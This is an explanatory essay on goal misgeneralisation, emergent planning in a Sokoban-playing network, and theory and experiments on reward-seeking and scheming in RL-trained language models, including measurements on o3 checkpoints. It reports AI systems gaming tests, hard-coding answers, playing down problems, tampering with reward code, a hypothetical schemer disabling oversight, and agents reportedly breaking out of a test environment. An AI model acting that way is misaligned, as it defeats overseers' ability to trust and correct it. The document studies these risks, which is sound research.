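CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train a network on 100,000 such levels. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach.

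The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles in the new levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

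The number of coins collected understates the failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.5%. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it.

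The reward was correct in every training level, and the CoinRun agent earned a low reward in the new levels, so this is not specification gaming, where an agent earns a high reward in an unintended way. Training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, just as Turner's robot could earn the same return by wanting clean floors or by liking red things.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the tests, and more variety in training helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

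Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests; twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

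The cheese maze suggests that a little variety in training is not always enough. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In the maze with the line, nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so it's hard to call the agent's choice a mistake. The keys are a clearer case, because they earn nothing by themselves, but an agent that needed them constantly in training kept gathering them when half were useless.

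### Two goals in one network

PPO trains a network that contains both a policy and a critic, which estimates future return. In CoinRun, the policy and the critic turned out to favour different things. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it.

Langosco and colleagues then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall. If the policy had aimed for what the critic rated most highly, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The policy's goal is therefore better described as "go right", and the critic's as "be at the wall". A planner that judged its plans with this critic would have headed for the wall, so even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not show what the same network would pursue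 if it were used differently.

### Does running right count as a goal?

Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether behaviour is directed at a goal. It compares two explanations of a path τ. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal R, and averages over the possible goals. The other assumes that it is following some fixed rule d, such as "turn left at a wall", and averages over the possible rules:

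p_agent(τ) = Σ(R) p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ(d) p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here η is the probability assigned to each goal or rule in advance. If the first number is larger, the path counts as goal-directed. In one simple grid, the researchers moved the goal and examined a path to its old position. The goal explanation made this path about eight million times more probable than the rule explanation did. For an agent that mostly wandered at random, fixed rules were the better explanation.

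The researchers scripted these paths themselves, because the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments such as CoinRun. The test also measures only behaviour. A network could run right by choosing between possible futures, or by following a fixed rule to go right and jump whenever an obstacle is close. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not show that the agent is an inner optimiser.

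*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, developed earlier discussions of inner optimisers into a general account. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser and an inner optimiser a mesa-optimiser. Not every trained network is a mesa-optimiser. An image classifier, for example, does not generally search for anything when it labels a picture. If training produces a mesa-optimiser, a safety property of the base optimiser may not carry over to it.

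This raises the questions of when training will produce an inner optimiser and what that optimiser's objective will be. CoinRun helps with the second question only by analogy, since it shows that a learned goal can differ from the reward.

An ability to search should be most useful when situations vary too much for a network to store a response to each, and when an early mistake can cause failure later. The network also needs enough computation before each action to compare its options. Sokoban meets the first two conditions, and researchers have studied a network that meets the third.

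### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle becomes unsolvable. In the version used for these studies, each level has four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The agent receives a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and 10 for completing the level, with a small penalty for each step.

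In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a type of network that plays Sokoban well. It has three layers, each with a cell for every square of the board, and each cell holds 32 numbers that carry over from one move to the next. A layer updates each cell mainly from the cells around it, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. The network has no built-in search procedure or model of the game, and its training algorithm is model-free.

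Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. They say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. High scores alone do not show that a network does this, so they looked for plans inside the network.

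### Reading the plan

Their main tool was the linear probe, a very simple classifier that tries to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. For each square, the probe had to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it would never do so again. The probe gives each of these five answers a score,

score(k) = w(k) · g

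where g is the list of 32 numbers in the cell for that square, and w(k) is a list of 32 weights for answer k. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. Bush and colleagues fitted the weights on 3,000 episodes, using what the agent went on to do as the correct answers, and tested them on 1,000 others. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent itself would next step onto each square.

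Accuracy was measured by the F1 score, which is 1 if a probe finds every case and raises no false alarms. In the network's second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A similar probe given the actual board, including the eight surrounding squares, scored about 0.4. The box probe was therefore reading predictions that the network had already computed.

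When drawn on the board, these predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. Each route grows forwards from the box and backwards from the target until the two parts meet, and several routes often grow at once. In one level, the first route led a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box. Within a few rounds of computation, the network replaced this route with a longer one that avoided the corridor.

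The network planned routes even in levels where the researchers had removed the agent, so that no move was possible. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes switched to the shorter route and sometimes kept the old one. Bush and colleagues suspect that it treats some routes as finished and stops trying to improve them.

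### Rewriting the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses. To check that the agent actually follows these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. If w(left) is the list of weights that the probe uses to recognise "left", adding it to a cell's activations should make the network treat "left" as part of its plan:

g′ = g + w(left)

The researchers built 200 Sokoban levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, it took the short path. They then edited the agent's internal representation of the level, writing "never" into the cells along the short path and the appropriate direction into the first cell of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases. Edits of similar size with random weights worked about 30% of the time. In another 200 levels, they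 tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route, and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases.

These levels were specially designed, and the edits continued for many steps. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used a harder test, with single edits at ordinary points in difficult levels. Its box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Using the probe to edit the plan changed the agent's action as intended 49% of the time on average, or 82% if an edit counted as successful when any of the three alternative directions worked. Edits using the probe for the agent's own movements worked only 7% of the time on average, which suggests that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and fits the agent's steps around that.

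When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it instead. A network that only carried out a stored sequence of moves could not recover this way.

### What extra thinking time adds

Researchers can give the network more time to compute by making the agent stand still at the start of a level. Bush and colleagues tested the effect of this extra time with a trap. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which makes the level impossible to finish.

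The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridors were two squares long. To solve at least half, it needed two extra steps when the corridors were ten squares long and three when they were fourteen. One would expect this if the network has to build a route backwards from the far end before it can represent that the entrance must stay clear. In another 200 traps, the agent solved none without extra time and the vast majority with it. Writing the missing part of the plan into the activations could also get the agent out of the trap without extra time.

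Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent often walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The plan tends to be poor when a circle begins, and it improves about 60% faster per step during circles than at comparable moments. Six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. The researchers also trained versions of the network that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these often stood still instead of circling. Training had apparently taught the agent to give up a little reward for time to plan.

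However, extra time has limited benefits. Six extra steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%, but its performance fell slightly with more than sixteen.

### Search or a collection of heuristics?

All this could be true even if the network does not search. It might instead have learned many rules of thumb about walls, boxes and corners that together produce sensible routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They could not find any record of a plan's value in the network, and the thinking time a level required did not match the amount of work done by A*, a standard search algorithm.

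A year later, much of the same team examined the network's weights directly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that it doesn't take a probe to read the plan. Each of the 32 numbers in a cell belongs to a channel that covers the whole board, and many channels simply stand for a direction, such as "a box will move right from here". The network builds a route in four stages:

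1. It activates a direction at squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Each update extends the activation by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Routes can turn, but the weights favour going straight.
3. A wall produces a negative activation, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so that another route can grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

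The researchers tested several of these stages by interfering with them. When they reversed the negative activation at a wall, the planned route went straight through the wall. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes. When the researchers erased the values these channels carried over from the previous step, the network solved 58% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number solved by about 10%. Four other networks, trained independently, had developed similar mechanisms.

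Each of these rules is a heuristic, because it involves only a square and its neighbours. But applying the rules repeatedly across the board generates alternative routes, discards those that fail and selects among the rest. I'd call that search, though it is narrower than the search built into AlphaZero, which compares moves by their predicted results. The Sokoban network looks for a route that works, using a method suited to grid puzzles.

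It also has limits. In the 2024 study, the network failed on every simple but long zigzag level of 16 × 16 squares or more, however much time it had to compute. The 2025 analysis found that it fails because the activation fades as a route gets longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25. Some of its behaviour remains unexplained, such as how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

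The DRC's layout also makes this kind of planning easy to learn, because it gives the network a map of the board and several rounds of computation per move. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of similar planning in a more ordinary network with no memory between moves. But they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### What the Sokoban network plans for

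The agent loses reward with every step, so a planner that maximised return would choose the shorter of two otherwise equal routes. The network usually does choose it, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of a route's activation does not depend on its length. The network tends to choose the shorter route because that route takes fewer updates to connect a box to a target.

They confirmed this by planting two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each lacking its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, it chose the shorter one. The output that predicts return seems to count the squares in the plan, so the network probably does estimate length, but it doesn't use this estimate to choose between routes.

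The 2025 paper concludes that the network is an inner optimiser whose objective differs harmlessly from its training reward. Calling the network an optimiser depends on accepting route-finding as optimisation, but the experiment with the planted routes is good evidence for the claim about its objective. Like the one-weight bandit policy, the network does not take reward as an input, so it could not adapt to a change in the reward with its weights frozen.

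Model-free training can therefore produce planning, and a network can plan for something other than the reward. The CoinRun agent's goal differed much more from its reward, but nobody has shown that it plans. An agent that planned and had a goal that far from its reward would be more worrying, because it could overcome unfamiliar obstacles to reach the wrong goal. Researchers could look for such an agent by training a Sokoban network only on levels with targets along the right-hand wall, then moving the targets and seeing where its routes lead.

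Evidence about language models is much less complete. The 2025 paper cites studies in which language models represented later words in advance when writing poetry and looked ahead in simple block-stacking tasks. These studies explain particular mechanisms, not a whole planning procedure, and the paper describes it as unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal. The Sokoban network was also easier to study because its plan was laid out like the board. A language model working on software has no such layout, so researchers would have to discover how it represents a plan before they could ask what the plan is for.

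## A simulated training run over many environments: when reward-seeking spreads

More varied training helped the CoinRun agent find the coin, because a policy of always going right lost reward once the coin moved. But varied training may not remove reward-seeking. A reward-seeker is an agent that forms a belief about what its grader (the automated process that scores its output) rewards and lets that belief guide its behaviour. It can score well wherever the designers put the coin, provided that belief is correct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues make this argument in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), and a mathematical model from the same year suggests that varied training could even encourage reward-seeking.

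### The behavioural selection model

The mathematical model builds on the behavioural selection model, an informal model that Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025. The informal model concerns cognitive patterns, which are parts of an AI's computation that influence its behaviour, such as a wish to please the user or a habit of checking for edge cases. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes during training lead training to strengthen it. Predicting what will drive an AI after training therefore means working out which patterns would gain the most influence in this way.

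Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects RL, gives a formula for the pressure on each pattern. In a simple policy-gradient model, the average update to a pattern's weight is

probability of the pattern × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model acts from a wish to help in 4% of its attempts at a task and from a wish for reward in 1%. Attempts from either motive always succeed and earn 1, while the other 95% fail and earn 0. The average reward is therefore 0.05, and both motives beat it by 0.95. The wish to help gets an update of 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038, and the wish for reward gets 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. The first update is four times as large because the wish to help was four times as common at the start, although both motives always succeed.

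Training puts no pressure on a pattern that never occurs, however much reward it would have earned. The pressure also weakens as the average reward approaches what the pattern earns.

### Three coding agents with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris use a causal diagram to sort motives by what they aim at. For a coding agent, a simplified version looks like this:

```
code that passes the tests
  → high reward
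    → influence over the deployed model
      → long-term power
```

Each step tends to cause the next. An agent can aim at any of them and still write code that passes the tests.

One agent seeks high reward. It works out what the grader checks and writes code to pass those checks, using any gap it can find in the tests.

Another agent has a long-term goal unrelated to coding and wants power to pursue it. It expects training to alter it if it scores badly, so it also works out what the grader checks and exploits the same gap. Mallen and Shlegeris call this agent a schemer; it seeks reward only as a means to its long-term goal.

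The last agent has no general goal of this kind. Training has given it a set of narrow drives, such as making error messages go away, writing in a style that graders like and hard-coding the answer to a faulty test. Mallen and Shlegeris call this a kludge. If training has tuned the drives well enough, this agent also passes every test and exploits the gap.

All three agents earn the same reward, so, as Turner argued, reward alone cannot favour one over another. But they would behave differently after deployment. The schemer might disable its oversight if it could do so safely. The kludge would be more likely to carry on with its habits, since it has no mechanism for seeking power in an unfamiliar situation. The reward-seeker's behaviour is less clear, because there may no longer be any reward to seek. It might behave as though it were still in training, especially if it could not be sure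 that training had ended.

A model's cheating on tests is therefore weak evidence about why it cheats. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely hard-code test cases and play down problems in their work, but calls this misbehaviour still somewhat incoherent, which would also fit a kludge. Telling the reward-seeker from the schemer is harder, and *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, says that no existing measurement does so. It proposes changing a model's beliefs about whether its graders have any power over its long-term goals. A schemer should lose interest in pleasing graders it believes have no such power, while a model that wants approval for its own sake should keep trying to please them.

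### Fitness-seekers

Reward is also not quite the thing that training selects for. What matters in the end is whether a pattern survives to influence the deployed model, and reward is the usual route to that. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses its title for the whole family of agents that aim at being selected or at something that closely leads to it. It describes three idealised members:

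- An agent that seeks **reward on the episode** wants a high score for the whole of its current task.
- An agent that seeks **return on the action** cares only about the rewards that follow its present action, because these determine how strongly training reinforces that action. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, it behaves just like the first agent.
- An agent that seeks **influence in deployment** wants to be the one doing the work, and would give up reward for this if necessary.

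Depending on the details of the algorithm, more reward may not lead to stronger selection. PPO, for example, usually stops an action's probability from changing by more than about 20% in one step. Beyond that point a larger return brings no more reinforcement, so an agent that took big risks for an enormous return would gain less influence than one that settled for a good return.

The differences would matter to a developer trying to find out what a model wanted. In what Redwood calls an honest test, the developer truthfully offers a model control of its own training on an isolated computer and watches whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its current reward should accept if it believed the offer, even though it would expect the developer to retrain it afterwards. A model that wanted influence in deployment would refuse and look well behaved. A developer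 who kept retraining models until they passed might therefore end up with one that had learned to distrust the offer, or one that wanted influence.

### What breaks the tie

If a reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge can all earn the maximum reward, factors other than reward must determine which one training produces. In the behavioural selection model, these factors are priors.

Pretraining determines how often a model has each kind of thought when RL begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that discussion of AI in the pretraining text shifted how aligned the resulting models were. Further training weakened this effect but did not remove it. Geodesic's simulations suggest why a small initial difference could last. When two motives earned equal reward, the one that started out more common came to dominate, and it was impossible to tell from the training results which one it was. When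 the simulations drew a limited number of attempts at each step, as real training does, luck in the first few steps could also decide the outcome.

Unequal rewards can overcome a prior. Geodesic also simulated a model that could complete 80% of its tasks faithfully but cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating was rare at first, the model learned to do the tasks faithfully, and its average reward levelled off. Cheating still earned slightly more reward than average, so with enough further training it became the dominant behaviour.

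Training probably favours the reward-seeker and the schemer over the kludge because they are simpler. Each has a single general goal that every task strengthens, whereas only its own task strengthens a narrow drive. The schemer, however, also has to remember that reward is only a means and keep checking whether something else would serve its real goal better. If this extra reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, training never rewards it, and Redwood Research suggests the reasoning might fade away, leaving a fitness-seeker.

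Speed, however, favours narrow drives over reward-seeking. A reward-seeker has to work out what the grader will reward before it can act, while an agent with a narrow drive can act immediately. This delay lowers the reward-seeker's score when developers penalise long reasoning. The disadvantage would shrink if the reward-seeker could store its conclusions as habits, but it would then look more and more like a kludge.

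These considerations don't yield a forecast, because nobody knows how much weight to give each one. The model also barely covers reflection. An agent that thinks about its goals during a long deployment might change them, and even complete information about which patterns earned reward in training wouldn't predict the result.

### A toy model of the competition

*Physics of RL* turns part of this picture into equations, in order to ask when reward-seeking should replace behaviour that earns reward without any thought of it. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. With probability p the model reasons about reward and then acts accordingly, and otherwise it relies on skills specific to the task. If s is the average reward for attempts of the first kind and h the average for the rest, the expected reward is

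R = p × s + (1 − p) × h

In the post, s is the reward-seeking skill and h is the local skill. Both can improve with practice and reach a perfect score, so reward-seeking has no permanent advantage. The model may well never need reward-seeking, for example if it memorises the right action for every situation.

Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid of an adjustable parameter, like the chance of pulling left in the one-weight bandit policy: p = σ(z), s = σ(x) and h = σ(y). The slope of a sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so differentiating the formula for R gives the push on each parameter:

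- on the habit of reward-seeking, z: p(1 − p)(s − h)
- on the reward-seeking skill, x: p × s(1 − s)
- on the local skill, y: (1 − p) × h(1 − h)

The full model multiplies each push by a number called a learnability, so that some things can be easier to learn than others. The calculations below set all three learnabilities to 1.

Suppose that the model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, and that these attempts earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.4. The push on reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.00198. The push on local skill is 0.99 × 0.24 = 0.2376, which is 120 times as large. Local skill gets almost all the practice because the model relies on it in 99% of its attempts.

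In a single environment, reward-seeking therefore dies out despite its early advantage. Its probability rises only from 1% to about 1.003% by the time local skill catches up at 0.6. After that, reasoning about reward does worse than the alternative, so its probability starts to fall.

Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment in two ways. It can start with a large lead in skill and have time to spread because local skill improves slowly. Or reward-seeking skill may be so easy to learn that it overtakes local skill from an equal or worse start. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to learn from very few examples, which makes the second way more plausible. A model that already aims to satisfy its grader need only learn what the grader rewards, and can then use its general reasoning to work out how to provide it.

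### How many environments are enough?

Now suppose the model trains on many environments at once, all with the same starting numbers. A habit of working out what the grader rewards may transfer from one environment to another, while skill at parsing a particular file format may not. If the habit transfers perfectly, the pushes on it from all the environments add up. With 120 environments, the total push on reward-seeking is 120 × 0.00198 = 0.2376, equal to the push on local skill in each environment.

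With 120 environments, the two rates are equal only at the start of training, and both then change, so 120 is not the threshold at which reward-seeking takes over. Following the equations to the end of training gives two different thresholds, depending on what transfers between environments. If the habit transfers perfectly but the skill at pleasing graders does not, reward-seeking comes to dominate only with about 300 environments or more. If the skill also transfers perfectly, a little over 50 are enough, because reward-seeking attempts keep improving and local skill never catches up.

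*Physics of RL* uses the term "critical diversity" for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. This number rises as the initial probability of reward-seeking falls. In both versions of the example, starting from 0.1% instead of 1% raises it about tenfold, to roughly 3,000 in one and 500 in the other. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and *Physics of RL* reports an approximately straight line for its own settings too. If the model is right, making reward-seeking rare before RL begins would help prevent it from winning, but developers could undo the benefit by adding more environments.

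Real environments differ from one another, so the post also simulates environments that vary. Each has a random position in an abstract space, and training in one environment transfers more to those closer to it. Learning speeds, starting skills and initial rates of reward-seeking also vary at random. The simulations use up to 10,000 environments, which are clustered in four dimensions, clustered in 100 dimensions, or spread out with some distant outliers.

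Reward-seeking again increased with the number of environments, assuming that it improves performance on average and transfers at least as well as direct skill at the tasks. The lines for the three arrangements had similar slopes. The exact numbers of environments mean little, because the simulations rescaled each arrangement to bring its critical diversity into a convenient range.

### Objections to the toy model

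The result depends heavily on which skills count as local. One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The same is true of reading instructions carefully, or of trying to do what the user asked. In the example with identical environments, adding environments favours reward-seeking only if it transfers better than the alternative. If both transferred equally well, both would speed up equally and the ratio would stay at 120. Wanting to do what the user intended looks about as general as reward-seeking, so the model gives no reason to expect reward-seeking to beat it unless graders often reward something else.

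Apollo Research argues that whenever a model notices a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers intended, and correctly guesses what the grader rewards, training teaches it to put reward first. In the toy model, this would appear as a gap in skill. Developers could reduce the conflict through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the rewarded behaviour is what they intend. Apollo expects this to slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it, and thinks it could backfire where the model had not noticed a conflict.

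Another reader wanted the model to include a penalty for each skill the network learns. Without one, learning 10,000 local skills is no harder than learning one general skill. With a penalty, reward-seeking might win whatever its initial probability, because it would replace all those separate skills. But if pleasing the grader still required the local skill, as it surely does when the grader checks a difficult proof, the penalty could count against reward-seeking, because the network would have to learn it in addition to the local skill. The toy model also leaves out this dependence, since it treats the two skills as entirely separate. The post says this is probably unrealistic and suggests a version in which local skill also helps reward-seeking attempts, which it predicts would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

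The division of attempts into two kinds is also crude. An agent might think briefly about the grader and then do the task conscientiously, or plan far ahead to exploit a flaw in the scoring without regarding the scoring process as something it could alter. One commenter on the post argued that it conflated whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats its grader as part of the world it can act on. An agent could do either without the other. So even if the simulation correctly predicted a rise in reward-seeking, it would not predict that the agent would try to take control of its own reward signal, as Cohen's agent does.

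Using a single number for reward-seeking also assumes that it spreads evenly across situations. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The models in its controlled experiments could already reason in more than one way. RL training on mixtures of two types of problem taught them to match the type of reasoning to the type of problem, and the share of forward reasoning came to equal the share of problems that suited it. Forward reasoning became more common overall simply because more of the problems suited it. Reward-seeking might spread in the same way, becoming routine in coding tasks with visible tests and staying rare in conversation. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat it as a property of a model in a particular range of situations.

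Another problem is that the equations follow the average update, which was a poor guide to what any particular robot would learn about its reward button. A model that reasoned about reward once in a billion attempts would probably never have the habit reinforced in practice, regardless of how many environments the equations required.

Nobody has yet measured the model's learnabilities or rates of transfer in a real language model. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring them in small experiments, arguing that a full-scale training run is too complicated to test the assumptions one by one. Researchers would first build environments in which reasoning about the grader helps, and fine-tune several copies of a language model to reason about it at different rates. They would then train the copies on one environment at a time and measure how far the habit and the skill carried over to the others. Finally,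 they would train on larger and larger sets of environments. If the model is right, the larger the set, the lower the starting rate reward-seeking should need to take over.

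## OpenAI's o3: measuring reward-seeking during training

Language models are prone to specification gaming, earning reward through unintended solutions such as writing a test's expected answers into the code. *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

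In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Alex Turner disputes the view that such behaviour proves reward is these models' goal. He points out that the usual term, reward hacking, has covered two different things since 2016. Reward optimisation means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Specification gaming doesn't require aiming for the signal, since a model can hard-code an answer just to make a test pass. Turner thinks researchers have observed almost entirely specification gaming, whereas his 2022 essay was about reward optimisation. The shared term confused even him, and he had drafted a partial retraction before he noticed that the new evidence concerned a different claim.

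A model's written reasoning is also ambiguous. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or repeating descriptions of how AIs think from its pretraining text. It may want reward as a means to something else, or it may value reward for its own sake. Turner argued against only the last of these possibilities.

The boundary between the two behaviours is not always clear. One reader of the essay brought up a model that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of the function. But Cohen's advanced agent holds a piece of paper in front of the camera, and Cohen counts that as tampering.

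A third reader took a middle position on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. On this view, o3 really does want to "solve the task" in some coding situations, and will do strange new things to solve it that training never rewarded. But what counts as solving the task for o3 is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, so it can include interfering with the tests. The reader still thought o3 probably would not short-circuit its own reward signal if it could.

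The distinction affects what developers should work on. If they expect a model to want the reward signal itself, they should concentrate on securing the signal and worry less that the model will learn some unrelated goal. Others in the discussion doubted that the distinction matters, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite, but continual learning would introduce one.

### Turner's evidence and predictions

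Turner's main evidence about reward optimisation comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They tried to lead the language model Claude towards tampering with its own reward by training it on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, beginning with flattery. In the final task, which they used only as a test, the model could rewrite the code that computed its reward. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

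This supports Turner on tampering, because training that repeatedly rewarded gaming almost never led to tampering. But a version of Claude trained only to be helpful never tampered, so the earlier tasks did have a small effect. The experiment also doesn't show what a model would do if tampering had regularly earned it reward. Turner acknowledges that a model can optimise reward without tampering, by choosing whatever action it expects to score best, and that he knew of no reliable test for this motive.

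He has put his forecast in a form that evidence could refute. He predicts that nobody will publish a result showing a system trained with RL that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, the system takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward. It does so more than 70% of the time, across a diverse range of tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard RL, not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of maximising it.
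- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

His other prediction is about an even stronger result, which would meet these conditions and also rule out imitation of stories about misbehaving AIs. Researchers could rule out imitation by repeating the experiment on a model that had never read about AI, by removing the stereotype from the model, or by tracing the behaviour to RL alone.

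### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a test for the motive that Turner could not measure. A model that serves its user behaves identically to one that serves its grader as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. The team therefore created situations in which the model believed the grader would reward something other than what the user wanted, and observed which one the model followed.

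Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt does not work well. The team wanted to use false and rather silly preferences, which a model might not believe from a prompt. Models also recognised the set-up as a test. In one example, a model concluded that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Its answer looked loyal to users, but its reasoning was reward-seeking.

The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, that describe a world where the belief is true. In one, OpenAI's chief executive tells his staff that double quotation marks are a commitment and not just a matter of style. The team generated about 4,600 documents for each preference of each authority. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer, never how AI models respond, because a model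 might otherwise copy the behaviour.

An early version of the method, which changed beliefs about one authority at a time, failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learned of a grader's preference might follow it because it assumed that users shared it.

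The final version always sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants double quotation marks and the users want single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs in which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measurement is

gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

If the first copy uses double quotation marks 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

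For most comparisons, the researchers first convert each rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 54% adds 0.16 to the log-odds, and a rise from 95% to 99% adds 1.65. In the example with 70% and 30%, the gap is 1.69.

They measured three choices of this kind, all of them matters of taste:

- double or single quotation marks;
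- building a list in one compact expression or in an explicit loop;
- catching errors and carrying on, or stopping as soon as something goes wrong.

### A check on models with known loyalties

To check that the method didn't always identify the grader, the team first tested it on models they had trained to please a known party. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

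On 100 short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. When the grader and the users disagreed about lists, for example, the version trained to favour the grader did so by 81 points. The results were similar on three other sets of tasks, except that the version trained to favour users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and training had moved it towards the users on every set. The check is useful but limited, because these models were trained on a fairly small number of examples, and a preference that developed during a long RL run might be harder to detect.

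### Four stages of o3's training

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from an RL run that OpenAI used to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training.

The team compared four authorities: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The law served as a control because it has little relevance to writing code. Each of the six possible pairs required three style choices and two opposite sets of beliefs, so the team had to train 36 copies of every checkpoint.

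The researchers tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks, including the four from the earlier check. In the other ten, the model wrote a little code in a situation with an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the code's style. Each copy gave about 300 answers per set, so the average gap for one pair of authorities at one checkpoint is based on roughly 25,000 answers.

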